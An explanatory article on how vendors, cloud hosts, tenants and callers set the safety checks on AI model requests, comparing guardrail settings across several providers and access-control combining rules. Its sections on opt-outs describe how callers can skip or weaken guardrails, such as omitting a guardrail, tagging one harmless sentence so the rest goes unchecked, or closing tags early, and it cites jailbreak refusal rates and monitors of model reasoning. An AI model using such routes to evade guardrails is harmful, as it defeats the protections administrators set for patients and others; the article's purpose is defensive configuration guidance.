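# Who decides which safety checks run on an AI request

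## The checks on a request and the parties that can set them

Most organisations that use large AI models have their software send requests over the internet to another company, which runs the model and returns a response. A request contains a prompt, which is the text for the model to answer, and settings, such as which model to use. Half a dozen safety checks can run on the request and response. A safety check is any step that can block, change, reroute, flag or record either one for safety reasons. Often one party builds a check and another configures it, so finding out who decides which checks run takes some work.

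The vendor is the company that makes the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The host is the cloud service through which customers reach the model, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. When a customer calls OpenAI's own API (the interface through which programs send requests), OpenAI is both vendor and host. The tenant is the customer organisation that holds the account, usually with divisions and projects inside it. The caller is whatever sends a particular request on that account: a program, the key it uses, or the developer behind it. The end user is the person whose words the caller passes on.

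### From the end user to the model and back

Suppose a hospital employee types a question into an assistant that the hospital's developers built. The assistant may first send the question to a gateway, which is software that routes requests from callers to one or more vendors and can add checks. The tenant's staff usually run the gateway. LiteLLM, one such gateway, lets them choose when each check runs, and this one line of configuration determines whether the same detector can stop a request or only record it. A check can run on the input before the model call, or in parallel with the call while the gateway holds the response until the check finishes. It can also run after the call on both input and output. In logging-only mode, it scans the logged text after the call and doesn't affect the response.

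The host's guardrail runs next. It is a named bundle of checks that the tenant can configure, using classifiers the host builds. As of September 2026, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock evaluates the input against all the guardrail's policies at the same time, which can include filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words and sensitive information. If one of them triggers, Bedrock discards the model call and returns a preconfigured message. On Foundry, Microsoft returns an error that names the category of harm.

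A tenant has limited control over a guardrail. AWS updates the underlying classifiers automatically, so a tenant that changes nothing can still get different results a few months later. Google, however, says in *Safety and content filters* (July 2026) that it will not update the adjustable filters for Gemini model versions it has already released. The checks can also differ between parts of a prompt. In its chat interface, Microsoft scans the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and checks documents inside the prompt for other risks if the developer has marked them as documents.

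One service can also detect a violation while another blocks it. Model Armor, Google's screening service, works with models on Google's cloud and elsewhere. In "inspect only" mode, it logs a violation and lets the text through. Google's *Model Armor overview* explains that in "inspect and block" mode, it returns a verdict and the service that called it has to do the blocking. A tenant that builds its own integration therefore has to write the code that blocks the text.

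The vendor builds and sets its safety classifiers, a separate layer of smaller automated models that judge whether a request or response falls in a restricted area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (November 2026) describes classifiers on its recent Claude models that can decline a request before the model has written anything or partway through the answer. The caller then gets a successful response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A tenant that monitors only error rates will miss these refusals because they don't count as errors.

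Anthropic sets these safeguards separately for each model, but the caller can influence what happens after a refusal. If the caller fills in a field for fallback models, Anthropic can reroute the request to another Claude model and report which one answered. The end user may see only the answer. OpenAI can also take a milder step when it suspects that a user is violating its policies. It may hold back a streamed response, which would normally appear word by word, while it runs additional checks.

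Some vendor checks use information that no other party can see. Activation probes, for example, are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents them as a promising alternative to monitors that read text, which can add significant delay and computation. A gateway has only the text, so it can't run a probe on someone else's model. Other vendor checks monitor the model more than the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the reasoning and actions of its Astra models for unauthorised behaviour. If they trigger, people working in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may get the chance to review the action, while a task sent through the API just stops.

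The model's own training is another check. Vendors train models to decline harmful requests, partly with feedback from human or AI raters on example answers. A trained refusal arrives as ordinary text, and neither the host nor the tenant can turn it on or off, though the vendor may vary it. For example, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's training. OpenAI adds classifiers and later detection, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes separate classifiers as standard for frontier models.

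In the Gemini API for developers, Google nonetheless leaves the adjustable filters, which cover categories such as hate speech, off by default. Google's *Safety settings* (May 2026) gives the model's "inherent safety" as the reason. This conflicts less with the probes paper than it seems to, because Google keeps other filters that callers can't adjust. For its cloud, Google lists such filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

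After the model answers, the host's guardrail runs again on the output and can block or change the answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking, which replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, and a detect mode, which reports what the guardrail found without acting on it. Microsoft calls its version of detect mode "annotate" and lets the text through with labels that give the category and severity. When the model works as an agent, meaning it uses tools such as a database search, Microsoft can also scan what the agent sends to a tool and what comes back. Both scans were in preview, an early release stage, in June 2026.

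The last check comes after the response and applies to the account. Vendors look for patterns across many requests, and OpenAI may warn an organisation, block one of its end users or end the organisation's access to a model.

### Severity and confidence

A filter for self-harm or violence needs a threshold, since very few tenants want to block every mention of either. Microsoft's thresholds are based on severity, which it grades as safe, low, medium or high. For self-harm, a medical or statistical discussion is safe. Low covers personal experiences of self-harm described by someone seeking professional help. Medium covers fantasies and wishes about self-harm, bullying that incites it, and texts that seek or give advice on how to do it. High covers methods of suicide and anything that glorifies it. The boundaries are blurry, since "personal experiences" appear under both low and medium and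 the classifier has to tell them apart.

By default, the filter blocks prompts and responses rated medium severity or higher. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters* (December 2025), every customer can move the threshold to low or high, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or set it only to annotate. For image models, Microsoft sets a stricter default that blocks content from low severity up.

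AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock grades how confident its classifier is that content is harmful. The grade does not measure how severe the content is. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity hate is an outburst that calls someone stupid, which Microsoft's default allows. Bedrock's classifier could be highly confident that the same sentence is an insult, in which case Bedrock would block it at every strength except "None". If the classifier has low confidence that a vague remark is a threat, only the strictest strength will block it.

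The names of the settings make this worse, because a "high" setting is the loosest at Microsoft and the strictest at Amazon.

| Name of the setting | Microsoft Foundry blocks | Amazon Bedrock blocks | Google Model Armor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | High confidence only | Low, medium and high confidence |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high confidence | Medium and high confidence |
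| High | High severity only | Low, medium and high confidence | High confidence only |

In June 2026, Microsoft labelled its low threshold "least restrictive" and its high threshold "most restrictive", which contradicts the behaviour it described in the same lines. The labels are wrong, because a low threshold blocks more than a high one.

The Gemini API on Google's cloud can filter responses by both the probability and the severity of harm. By default, Google blocks a response if either score reaches the threshold. The same filter set in Google's web console uses only the probability score.

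### Writing, attaching and choosing a policy

When people say that a security team "controls the guardrail", they can mean three things. The team may write the policy, which sets the checks and their thresholds. It may attach the policy to an account, a project or a model. Or it may choose which policy applies to a single request. Often, no single person holds all three powers.

Microsoft Foundry keeps creating a guardrail, attaching it, and selecting it for a request fairly distinct. Microsoft requires the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher to create and manage guardrails. In a separate step, someone assigns the guardrail to an agent or to a deployment, which is the tenant's own named instance of a model. A caller can also name a guardrail in a request header called x-policy-id, and Microsoft's sample call uses an ordinary API key as its only credential. If no guardrail of that name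 exists, the caller gets an error, so the caller can only choose among guardrails that other people created. How much this restricts the caller depends on which guardrails exist.

Someone who edits a guardrail that is already in use also changes the checks on every model and agent that has it, without changing any assignments. An organisation that tightly controls assignments but lets many people edit guardrails therefore still lets many people change the checks.

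Other hosts divide these powers differently. On Bedrock, a caller can name a guardrail in the request, which both chooses the guardrail and attaches it. The Gemini API goes further by letting the caller set the threshold for each category in the request, so the caller in effect writes a small policy each time. For Model Armor, Google's *Configure floor settings* (August 2026) describes a dedicated administrator role for floors, the minimum settings meant to hold across many policies. Whoever holds this role writes limits on other people's policies.

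### A hospital group with two policies

In this invented case, every setting resembles one that a current host offers. The tenant is a hospital group. Its security team requires the checks on all the group's AI use to block self-harm content of medium severity or higher and to redact (remove or mask) patient data.

On Foundry, the self-harm rule would match the default, so a project would comply with it even if nobody working on the project had heard of the security team. But redaction would require somebody to turn on Microsoft's check for personal information, which was off by default in December 2025.

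The group's psychiatry project wants the filter to block only high-severity content. Under Microsoft's definitions, a general discussion of treatment would probably count as safe, but a clinical note that quotes a patient's wish to self-harm could well be rated medium, and psychiatrists write such notes every day. The security team has a case too, because a filter set to high would also let through bullying and requests for advice on self-harm.

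The group's account contains both policies, each under its own name. When a psychiatrist asks the project's assistant to summarise a set of notes, the program behind the assistant sends a request that names the looser policy.

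## When a caller's choice of checks amounts to an opt-out

If the hospital security team's medium threshold is only a default, the psychiatry program can get past it by naming the looser policy, because a default applies only when nobody chooses another setting. If the threshold is a floor, which is a minimum set of checks that parties lower in the hierarchy cannot weaken, the host will still block medium-severity content whichever policy the program names.

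A caller-selectable check is one that the caller can turn on or off, or make more or less strict, in the request. It can have a floor, which is a minimum that callers can exceed but not go below. It usually also has a default, which applies when a request omits the setting. A strict default protects those requests, but callers can override it, so only a floor limits how far they can loosen the check.

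People often call a check "mandatory" without saying who can't remove it. If a security team imposes a filter on every program in a project but the project's administrator can still detach it, the filter is mandatory only for the programs.

### Mandatory and discretionary control

Computer security has long distinguished rules that users can change from rules they can't. An early US Department of Defense standard tied "mandatory" security to the military's levels of classification. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), a paper from the US National Security Agency, argued that this definition was too narrow. It called a policy mandatory if an administrator tightly controls both the rules and the attributes they depend on, such as the label "secret" on a file. If ordinary users may help set either, the policy is discretionary.

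*Mandatory access control (MAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives a military example in which a document's owner can't decide who holds a top-secret clearance and can't relabel the document from top secret to secret. Under discretionary control, as NIST describes it, the owner decides who should have access.

For AI requests, who sets the attributes matters as much as who sets the rules. A security team could write the rule "check all text from outside the organisation" and prevent callers from editing it, but if each caller labels its own text as coming from inside or outside, the callers still decide what the host checks. NIST's definition covers this case because it bars users under a mandatory policy from choosing the attributes of newly created objects, and every prompt is a newly created object.

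Loscocco and colleagues argued that discretionary controls cannot enforce a mandatory policy because they rely on each user to uphold it. One careless mistake by one user can break the policy for everyone, and a malicious user can break it deliberately. Even when users are careful, a flawed application may skip a required step or change a setting without their knowledge.

Their subject was operating systems, and the comparison is limited because an operating system can control every file on a machine, while a model's host controls only the requests that reach it. The point about carelessness still applies well. If a hospital group runs 40 programs, each with an independent 2% chance of a wrong safety setting, the chance that at least one program is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

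### A test for opt-outs

A party has an opt-out from a check if some request it is able to send gets the same service without that check.

Callers have an opt-out if even one request they could send would skip the guardrail, however rarely anyone sends it. Logs in which every request passed through the guardrail therefore don't rule out an opt-out, since callers may not have used it yet.

A party is "able to send" a request if its technical permissions allow it. A staff handbook rule against using the looser policy may discourage people from opting out, but it doesn't remove the opt-out. For administrators, the test must also cover requests they could send after changing any settings their role lets them change.

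"The same service" means the same model doing the same job. AWS lets an organisation exempt some models from a guardrail, and its sample policy exempts two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. A caller that wants a written answer gains nothing from sending its prompt to one of those. If the exempt model were a slightly older chat model, the caller might find it good enough, and it would be less clear whether choosing that model amounted to an opt-out.

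A caller can opt out of a required check by making it less strict. If a hospital's security team asks for a self-harm filter set to medium on Microsoft's scale and the caller changes it to the less strict high setting, the caller has opted out of the filter the team asked for, even though a filter still runs.

### Leaving a check out or naming a weaker one

A caller on Amazon Bedrock can use the same model without a guardrail by leaving the guardrail's name out of the request, unless something else requires it. *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated test for this gap, sold by the monitoring software company Datadog. The test examines a customer's access policies, which set who may do what on AWS, and fails any that allow calls to Bedrock models without requiring a guardrail. It also fails policies that allow every action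 on Bedrock, since those include model calls.

AWS has given administrators two ways to stop callers from skipping a guardrail. The first, announced in March 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, is an access policy that can require a specific guardrail on model calls. The caller still has to name the guardrail, and a call without it fails. The second, announced on April 3, 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, lets a central team apply a guardrail automatically across all the organisation's accounts, so it runs even if the caller doesn't name it.

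An access policy that accepts any guardrail is much weaker than one that requires a particular guardrail, because a caller can satisfy it with the loosest one on the account. The same problem can arise wherever callers pick a policy by name. In NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model*, the request to the guardrails server has a field for the configuration to use, which the example sets to "content_safety". If such a server also has a looser configuration and accepts either name from anyone, every caller can opt out of any checks the looser one lacks.

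Once the hospital's second policy exists, the program that answers billing questions may be able to select it too. The policy was meant as an exception for one project, but any caller that can select it can use it to opt out of checks.

### Marking which text to check

Bedrock's input tags let a caller mark the parts of a prompt that a guardrail should check, by putting one label before a passage and another after it. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the guardrail skips everything outside the tags. If the prompt has no tags, the guardrail checks all of it, except that the filter for prompt attacks (attempts to get around the developer's instructions or the model's safeguards) doesn't work without tags. A developer who doesn't know about tags therefore gets the widest content filtering but no filtering for prompt attacks.

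AWS offers tags to let developers check only the text that needs it, rather than to help them evade checks. A prompt may contain the developer's standing instructions, search results from trusted documents, and a user's question, and only the question may need checking. In a long conversation, the guardrail may already have checked the earlier messages. AWS charges by the amount of text each safeguard processes, so skipping text that doesn't need checking saves money. It also makes the application faster.

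Suppose the hospital's assistant ran on Bedrock. The psychiatry project could tag only the psychiatrist's question and leave the patient notes untagged, as trusted documents. A note quoting a patient would then no longer cause the self-harm filter to block the request. But every other check in the guardrail would also skip the notes, including the one for patient data. The security team might accept the change to the self-harm filter but would surely object to losing the patient-data check. The psychiatrists might be disappointed too, since the guardrail would still check the summary and could block it.

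If a developer has chosen to add a guardrail, tags only adjust the developer's own check. They become an opt-out when an administrator has imposed the guardrail. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explained how to do this while the feature was still in preview. An AWS organisation has a management account and many member accounts, and administrators of the management account could impose a guardrail on all of them. They also had to decide what to do about tags. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* listed two values for this required setting:

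- With "honor", the guardrail checked only the tagged text if a request contained tags.
- With "ignore", the guardrail checked the whole request regardless of tags.

Under "honor", a member account could opt out of the input check by tagging one harmless sentence. The guardrail would then skip the rest of the input, though it would still check the output. AWS's tutorial recommended "ignore" to stop member accounts from bypassing the guardrail, but the sample policy below that advice was set to "honor", so an administrator who copied it left the opt-out in place.

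The tutorial's final test would not have caught the mistake. The administrator sends a call from a member account and looks for the guardrail's assessment in the response. If the call has no tags, the guardrail checks all of it under either setting. To find the opt-out, the administrator would also have to send a tagged call.

AWS has since replaced the setting, which its programmers' reference page *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration* marks as deprecated. According to the May 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, administrators choose between "comprehensive", which checks everything, and "selective", which checks only tagged text. They can choose separately for the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and for the conversation's messages. If they choose nothing, AWS applies "comprehensive". This is an improvement because an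 administrator who overlooks the setting now gets the stricter behaviour.

Under "selective", if a request has no tags, the guardrail checks all the messages but none of the system prompt. AWS's new sample policy uses "selective" for the system prompt and "comprehensive" for messages. That makes sense if the system prompt contains only instructions that a developer wrote and reviewed. But a hospital program might also insert a patient's record there as background, and under the sample policy the guardrail would not check that record.

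AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends "comprehensive" as the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on callers to identify sensitive content correctly. It recommends "selective" for administrators who trust callers to tag the right content and want to avoid unnecessary processing, for example when a caller combines users' text with text it has already validated.

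This is sensible, but a trusted caller has to be competent as well as honest. A well-meaning developer may treat a folder of documents as trusted and later let outsiders add files to it, which would increase the risk without changing the tags. An administrator could reasonably choose "selective" for one careful team, but across hundreds of member accounts, some caller will almost certainly get the tags wrong.

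The table below applies the opt-out test to the input check on Bedrock. It assumes that the calling program can't change settings outside its requests, and that enforcement covers the model and region the program uses.

| Arrangement | Does the calling program have an opt-out? | Does its account's administrator have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Callers may name a guardrail | Yes, by leaving it out | Yes |
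| An access policy requires a particular guardrail in each request | Yes, for untagged text | Yes, by changing the access policy |
| Account-level enforcement, "comprehensive" | No | Yes, by changing the enforcement |
| Organisation-level enforcement, "comprehensive" | No | No |
| Organisation-level enforcement, "selective" for messages | Yes, for untagged text | Yes, for untagged text |

### Choosing the strictness

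Some vendors let the caller set how strict a check is for each request. The less checking that remains at the loosest setting, the closer this comes to an opt-out.

A caller of OpenAI's image models can use the "moderation" field to opt out of the standard level of filtering, but not to turn the filter off. As of November 2026, the field accepted "auto", the default, or "low". OpenAI's *Image generation* describes "auto" as standard filtering that seeks to limit some kinds of potentially age-inappropriate content, and "low" as less restrictive. OpenAI filters all prompts and images under its content policy at either setting.

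The "safety_mode" field offered by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, changes a safety instruction in the model's prompt. In strict mode, the instruction tells the model to reject any request for content related to violence, hate, misinformation or sex. In contextual mode, which is the default, the model may discuss these subjects but must not provide anything that could lead to harm. Cohere's *Safety Modes* gives the example of a request to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague, which the model refuses in strict mode and answers in contextual mode.

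As of November 2026, Cohere's callers could turn safety modes off only on models older than Command R7B, which came out in late 2024. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on in every mode. On newer models, callers can therefore opt out of strict mode but not the core protections, so a tenant's security team can't rely on the safety mode field to guarantee strict mode everywhere.

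Developers also can't get strict mode when a request includes tools or documents, because Cohere then uses contextual mode whatever the caller asked for. A hospital that set its assistant to strict and later connected it to a document library would lose strict mode without changing the setting.

The documentation also conflicts about Command A, a newer Cohere model that Oracle offers on its cloud. Cohere says the safety modes can't be turned off for this model, while Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)* lists an "Off" option that applies no safety mode. Oracle may have copied the options from an older model, or its version may behave differently. A tenant on Oracle's cloud should send a test request before relying on either page.

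Mistral, a French AI company, gives the caller the most control of the three. It used to offer a switch called "safe_prompt", which put a short instruction to avoid harmful content before the caller's messages. *Safe Prompt* now marks the switch as deprecated and recommends custom guardrails. In August 2026, *Moderation & Guardrailing* described these guardrails as running on the input before it reaches the model. The caller sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category, such as self-harm or personal information. A lower number is stricter, and 1 turns off the check for that category. The caller can also tell the service to ignore all categories the caller hasn't listed.

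A developer can attach these guardrails to an agent, and conversations with the agent inherit them. They are only defaults, because a caller can override them by including its own guardrails in the request. If the developer sets the self-harm threshold to 0.1, a caller can send 1 and get the same agent without the self-harm check.

### The argument against caller-selectable checks

Someone who sees all these settings might conclude that any check a caller can select is one the caller can avoid. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

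1. A higher party, such as a tenant's security team, requires a check because some requests should not get an answer without it.
2. The host lets callers change the check's presence, coverage or strictness in the request.
3. Nothing restores the check when a caller weakens it.
4. Some of the callers that send the dangerous requests will also weaken the check, whether through malice, carelessness or a software bug.
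5. So the check fails on some of the requests it was there to stop.

The host's rules alone determine whether an opt-out exists, and anyone can check this by reading the documentation and sending a few requests. Whether the opt-out does harm depends on who the callers are and why the check exists. The claim about callers is based on Loscocco and colleagues' reasoning about careless users and flawed software, which seems strong for a large organisation but much weaker for a team of three.

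### When callers can only add checks

A caller that can add checks but not remove them can't opt out of the checks set at higher levels, because the host applies those even if the caller leaves them out. Bedrock's enforced guardrails work this way. According to AWS, a guardrail from the organisation, one from the account and one named in the request all run, and the most restrictive control takes precedence. A caller therefore can't weaken the checks by naming a very loose guardrail.

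This protection works only if the caller can't change or delete the higher guardrail. The organisation's guardrail must belong to the management account and have a numbered version, which member accounts can't edit. By default, AWS also refuses to delete a guardrail that an enforcement depends on.

OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a simpler kind of addition for text, a field the caller can use to request harm scores on the input and output alongside the response. The model generates its answer as normal, and the application decides what to do with the scores. A caller that leaves the field out doesn't get the scores, but it doesn't avoid any block by OpenAI.

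A developer can't tell from the request alone whether a choice of checks only adds to the existing ones. Naming a guardrail in a request adds a check under Bedrock's enforcement, while including guardrails in a request to Mistral can replace the ones an agent already had. Tags are even easier to misread, because a caller who tags a passage for checking also removes the check from everything else if the host honours the tags.

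A caller who can only add checks can't weaken the required minimum, but the added checks can still cause other problems. Cohere's strict mode would be a poor choice for a history lesson on the plague. A developer who adds a very strict self-harm filter to a patient helpline may block answers to the people who most need them. AWS also charges for each enforced guardrail.

### When the caller is responsible

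Another reply is that the caller may be the right party to decide. If a developer runs a small company, holds the account and answers for the product, no one above them in the company requires the check, so an opt-out is a decision by the person in charge. The argument against letting callers choose checks then applies only to checks that the vendor or the law requires.

It may still be worth separating the developer's two roles. Loscocco and colleagues argued that mandatory controls remain useful even on personal computers, where the user may also be the administrator. The controls can protect the user from running untrustworthy software by accident, as long as the user's everyday role has less power than the administrator role. Similarly, a developer could impose a guardrail on the account and give the program a key that can't change it, so that a bug in the program can't loosen the guardrail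 but the developer still can.

In a larger organisation, the caller is usually a program, and several people may share its key. The request shows which key was used to select the looser policy but may not show who decided on it. Unless the organisation can trace that decision to a person, it is hard to argue that anyone is accountable for it.

### Whom the check protects

It also matters who suffers if the check is missing. A company may filter certain words to protect its own reputation, or detect false statements to keep its product useful. If it drops these checks, it bears much of the harm itself. But filters for child sexual abuse material protect people who have no part in the request and no say in its settings. A caller that waived such a filter would be accepting a risk on someone else's behalf.

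Some vendors already seem to separate the checks a caller can change from those a caller can't. Cohere lets callers choose how profanity and violence are handled, but not change its child safety protections. Google also keeps its filter for child sexual abuse material outside callers' control. Discretionary access control is based on a similar idea, since it lets an object's owner decide who can access it. But a hospital's patient notes describe people other than the caller, so a developer has a weak claim to decide alone whether the redaction check should run.

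Who a check protects often depends on where it is used. A self-harm filter may protect a patient in distress who talks to a chatbot at night, but it protects hardly anyone and gets in the way of care when a psychiatrist summarises notes. The host sees the text but often can't reliably tell which situation applies. The tenant usually can, which is a good reason to let it adjust this check, but the project that wants the exception shouldn't be the only one to judge it.

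### Servers and programs on a user's device

Checks that the caller can choose can still bind end users. Suppose the hospital offers its patients a phone app that sends each question to the hospital's server, which holds the key and builds the request to the model. Patients write the questions but can't set the fields for guardrails, tags or strictness, so only the server can opt out. This may be enough if the hospital is worried about patients' questions and trusts its own server.

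Now suppose the key is inside the app, which calls the model's host directly. A patient with some technical skill can extract the key and send any request it allows. The patient can then use every opt-out the hospital meant for its developers. A check that was safe to leave to the caller in the first design needs a minimum that the caller can't lower in the second, even though the host may receive identical requests from both.

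A server helps only if it controls everything that determines which checks run. Loscocco and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can tamper with the inputs to an access decision can subvert the decision. Bedrock's tags are such an input, and they sit in the same prompt as the user's words. AWS therefore recommends using a new random string in the tags for each request. If the string never changed, a malicious user could close the tag early and put text where the guardrail wouldn't check it. The server also has to write the safety settings itself, because if it copies them from the app's message, the patient gains the server's ability to opt out of checks.

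## Rules for combining conflicting policies

When a hospital group, one of its projects and a single request all set the same filter differently, the host needs a precedence rule to determine which setting applies. Designers of access-control systems, which control who can open a file or use a service, faced this problem long before prompt filtering existed. They published exact rules for resolving such conflicts, including what happens when evaluating a policy produces an error.

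### One request under three rules

Suppose Microsoft's severity levels are numbered 0 (safe), 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high), and a filter blocks content at or above its threshold. The hospital group sets the self-harm threshold at 2, and the psychiatry project sets it at 3. The project's program names the project's policy in its request, so the request's threshold is also 3. The notes in the request quote a patient's wish to self-harm, which the classifier rates 2.

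Under a rule called "most restrictive wins", every party's checks run, each at the strictest setting any party has chosen. A lower threshold blocks more, so the strictest of the thresholds 2, 3 and 3 is 2. The notes reach that threshold, so the host blocks them.

Under "nearest wins", the setting closest to the request replaces those above it. The threshold is then 3, and the host lets the notes through because they fall below it.

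A conformance rule applies earlier, when someone writes the policy. The host rejects a new policy if it is looser than the one above it. The project's threshold of 3 is looser than the group's 2, so the project's developers get an error message. Their requests run under the group's threshold, which blocks the notes.

"Nearest wins" and "most restrictive wins" give different results here only for content of severity 2. Both allow anything milder and block severity 3. An administrator who tests the host with a harmless prompt and an extreme one therefore can't tell which rule it uses.

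The conformance rule lets the psychiatry project learn about the conflict while writing its policy, rather than when a psychiatrist's summary fails. But the comparison between the project's policy and the group's can go out of date. Suppose the group's threshold is 3 in January and the project saves a policy with the same threshold. If the group tightens its threshold to 2 in March, the project keeps its 3 unless the host rechecks old policies. A caller can also write a threshold directly into a request without saving a policy, so the host has to make the comparison on every request.

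### XACML's combining algorithms

XACML is a language for writing access rules, which the standards body OASIS first published in 2003. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) explains why it was needed. In a large company, the IT, legal, finance and personnel departments may each manage part of the security policy. Administrators used to configure separately each system that enforced the policy, so hardly anyone could see all the safeguards in effect. Organisations that use AI through several hosts and gateways face much the same problem.

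An XACML engine evaluates each policy against a request and gets one of four results. "Permit" and "Deny" mean what they seem to. "NotApplicable" means that the policy doesn't cover the request, and "Indeterminate" means that the engine couldn't reach a decision, usually because of an error. A combining algorithm then turns the separate results into one. The standard's main algorithms are:

- Deny-overrides: a single Deny decides the matter, whatever the other policies return.
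- Permit-overrides: a single Permit decides it.
- First-applicable: the engine goes through the policies in their listed order and takes the result of the first one that applies.
- Only-one-applicable: the engine expects exactly one policy to apply and returns Indeterminate if it finds more.

In the hospital example, the group's policy gives Deny and the project's policy gives Permit.

| Combining algorithm | Result for the psychiatrist's request |
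|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Permit |
| First-applicable, group's policy listed first | Deny |
| First-applicable, project's policy listed first | Permit |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate |

For a single filter, deny-overrides and "most restrictive wins" are the same rule. Each policy denies a request when the content's severity reaches that policy's threshold, so at least one policy denies it exactly when the severity reaches the lowest threshold. By the same reasoning, permit-overrides is equivalent to using the highest threshold. First-applicable is equivalent to "nearest wins" if the list starts with the policy closest to the request, so whoever orders the list decides which policy prevails.

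The only-one-applicable rule reports a conflict without resolving it, which can be useful if the administrators assumed their policies never overlapped. OASIS has removed the rule in a committee draft of XACML 4.0.

Errors make the rules harder to state. *The Logic of XACML*, by Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, argues that the standard's English wording invites misreading, and defines the algorithms formally. Suppose the group's policy can only deny, and it fails with an error while the project's policy returns Permit. Under deny-overrides in version 3.0, the result is Indeterminate, because the broken policy might have returned Deny. The standard also keeps an older version of the algorithm for combining policies as a "legacy" option, which treats any such error as a Deny. Two administrators who both chose "deny-overrides" could therefore get different results from the same broken policy.

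XACML policies can also impose obligations, which are actions that must accompany a decision, such as writing a log entry. The engine keeps an obligation only if its policy's result matches the final result. Suppose the project's policy permits a request and requires a log entry, while the group's policy denies it. Deny-overrides returns Deny and drops the project's obligation, so the project's log has no record of the blocked request. If two policies deny, the engine can stop at the first and never evaluate the other's obligations. The standard allows the engine to evaluate policies in any order, so the obligations it returns may vary. OASIS recommends an ordered version of the algorithm for anyone who can't accept this variation.

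This matters more for AI checks than for ordinary access control because many AI checks redact, label or record rather than allow or block. A precedence rule that settles only whether a request goes ahead doesn't determine whether the host still redacts the patient's name.

OASIS also warns about requests that no policy covers. Some web servers treat NotApplicable as permission, which is dangerous if the same thing can be written in several ways. For example, a web address with one character replaced by its numeric code may no longer match the policy that protects the page. OASIS generally recommends a fallback policy that denies everything the others don't cover. A guardrail that applies to a list of model names could have the same problem if the host also accepts another name for one of those models.

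### Permissions and limits in AWS IAM

AWS's Identity and Access Management service, or IAM, decides whether to allow a request to AWS, including a call to a Bedrock model. If no policy allows a request, AWS denies it, which AWS calls an implicit deny. An explicit deny is a policy statement that refuses particular requests, and it overrides any statements that allow them.

Some IAM policies grant permissions and others only limit them. An identity-based policy grants permissions to a user or to a role, which is an identity that people and programs can take on temporarily. Organisation policies limit what the users in an account can do, or what anyone can do with the account's resources. A permissions boundary limits one user or role, and a session policy limits one set of temporary credentials.

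AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how these combine in the language of sets. Let I be the set of requests that the identity-based policies allow. Let O, B and S be the sets that the organisation policies, the boundary and the session policy allow, and let D be the set of requests that any policy explicitly denies. If no policy is attached to the resource itself, the requests that succeed are:

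(I ∩ O ∩ B ∩ S) \ D

The symbol ∩ keeps only the requests that two sets share, and the backslash removes every request in D. If the boundary or session policy is missing, its set contains every request, so intersecting with it removes nothing.

A limit grants nothing, because every request that succeeds must be in I, whatever the other sets allow. If an organisation policy allows all Bedrock calls, a new program whose role has no permissions still can't make one. A developer who can edit identity-based policies can enlarge I, but a request still succeeds only if it is also in O, B and S. Lower-level administrators can therefore grant permissions freely, and the organisation doesn't need to review each grant to keep its own limits in force.

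Administrators attach resource-based policies to a resource, such as a storage folder, to grant access to whoever the policies name. Let R be the requests such a policy allows. Within one account, AWS normally adds R to I, since permission from either kind of policy is enough. But the effect of the limits depends on exactly whom the resource policy names, according to *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access* (AWS, 2025), a draft for AWS's European cloud.

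If the policy names a role, the boundary and session policy still apply:

((I ∪ R) ∩ O ∩ B ∩ S) \ D

The symbol ∪ joins two sets. If the policy names one particular session of that role, the permission goes directly to the session and escapes both:

(((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R) ∩ O) \ D

The wording of the policy can have the same effect. A resource policy can name one role in the usual field, or it can name everyone and then narrow the permission to that role with a condition. The two versions look almost equivalent, but the boundary and session policy limit the permission only in the first.

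Someone who manages a storage folder may therefore bypass a permissions boundary that an administrator relies on as a floor, without knowing the boundary exists. Organisation policies and explicit denies don't have this weakness, because O and D stay outside the brackets in both formulas. The formulas show the general structure but don't replace testing, because there are other exceptions, such as requests that cross from one account to another.

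### Cedar's forbid rule and what happens when it fails

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS in which developers write an application's access rules as separate policies. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the language's decision procedure. The engine collects every policy that evaluates to true for the request. It allows the request if at least one of these is a "permit" policy and none is a "forbid" policy, and otherwise denies it. The order of the policies does not affect the decision.

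AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* illustrates this with a photo-sharing application. A user, Jane, permits her friends to view an album, but the permission mistakenly covers a receipt she has tagged as private. The company running the application has a policy that forbids access to other people's private photos, so the engine refuses a friend's request to view the receipt. Adding more permits for the receipt would not change the result.

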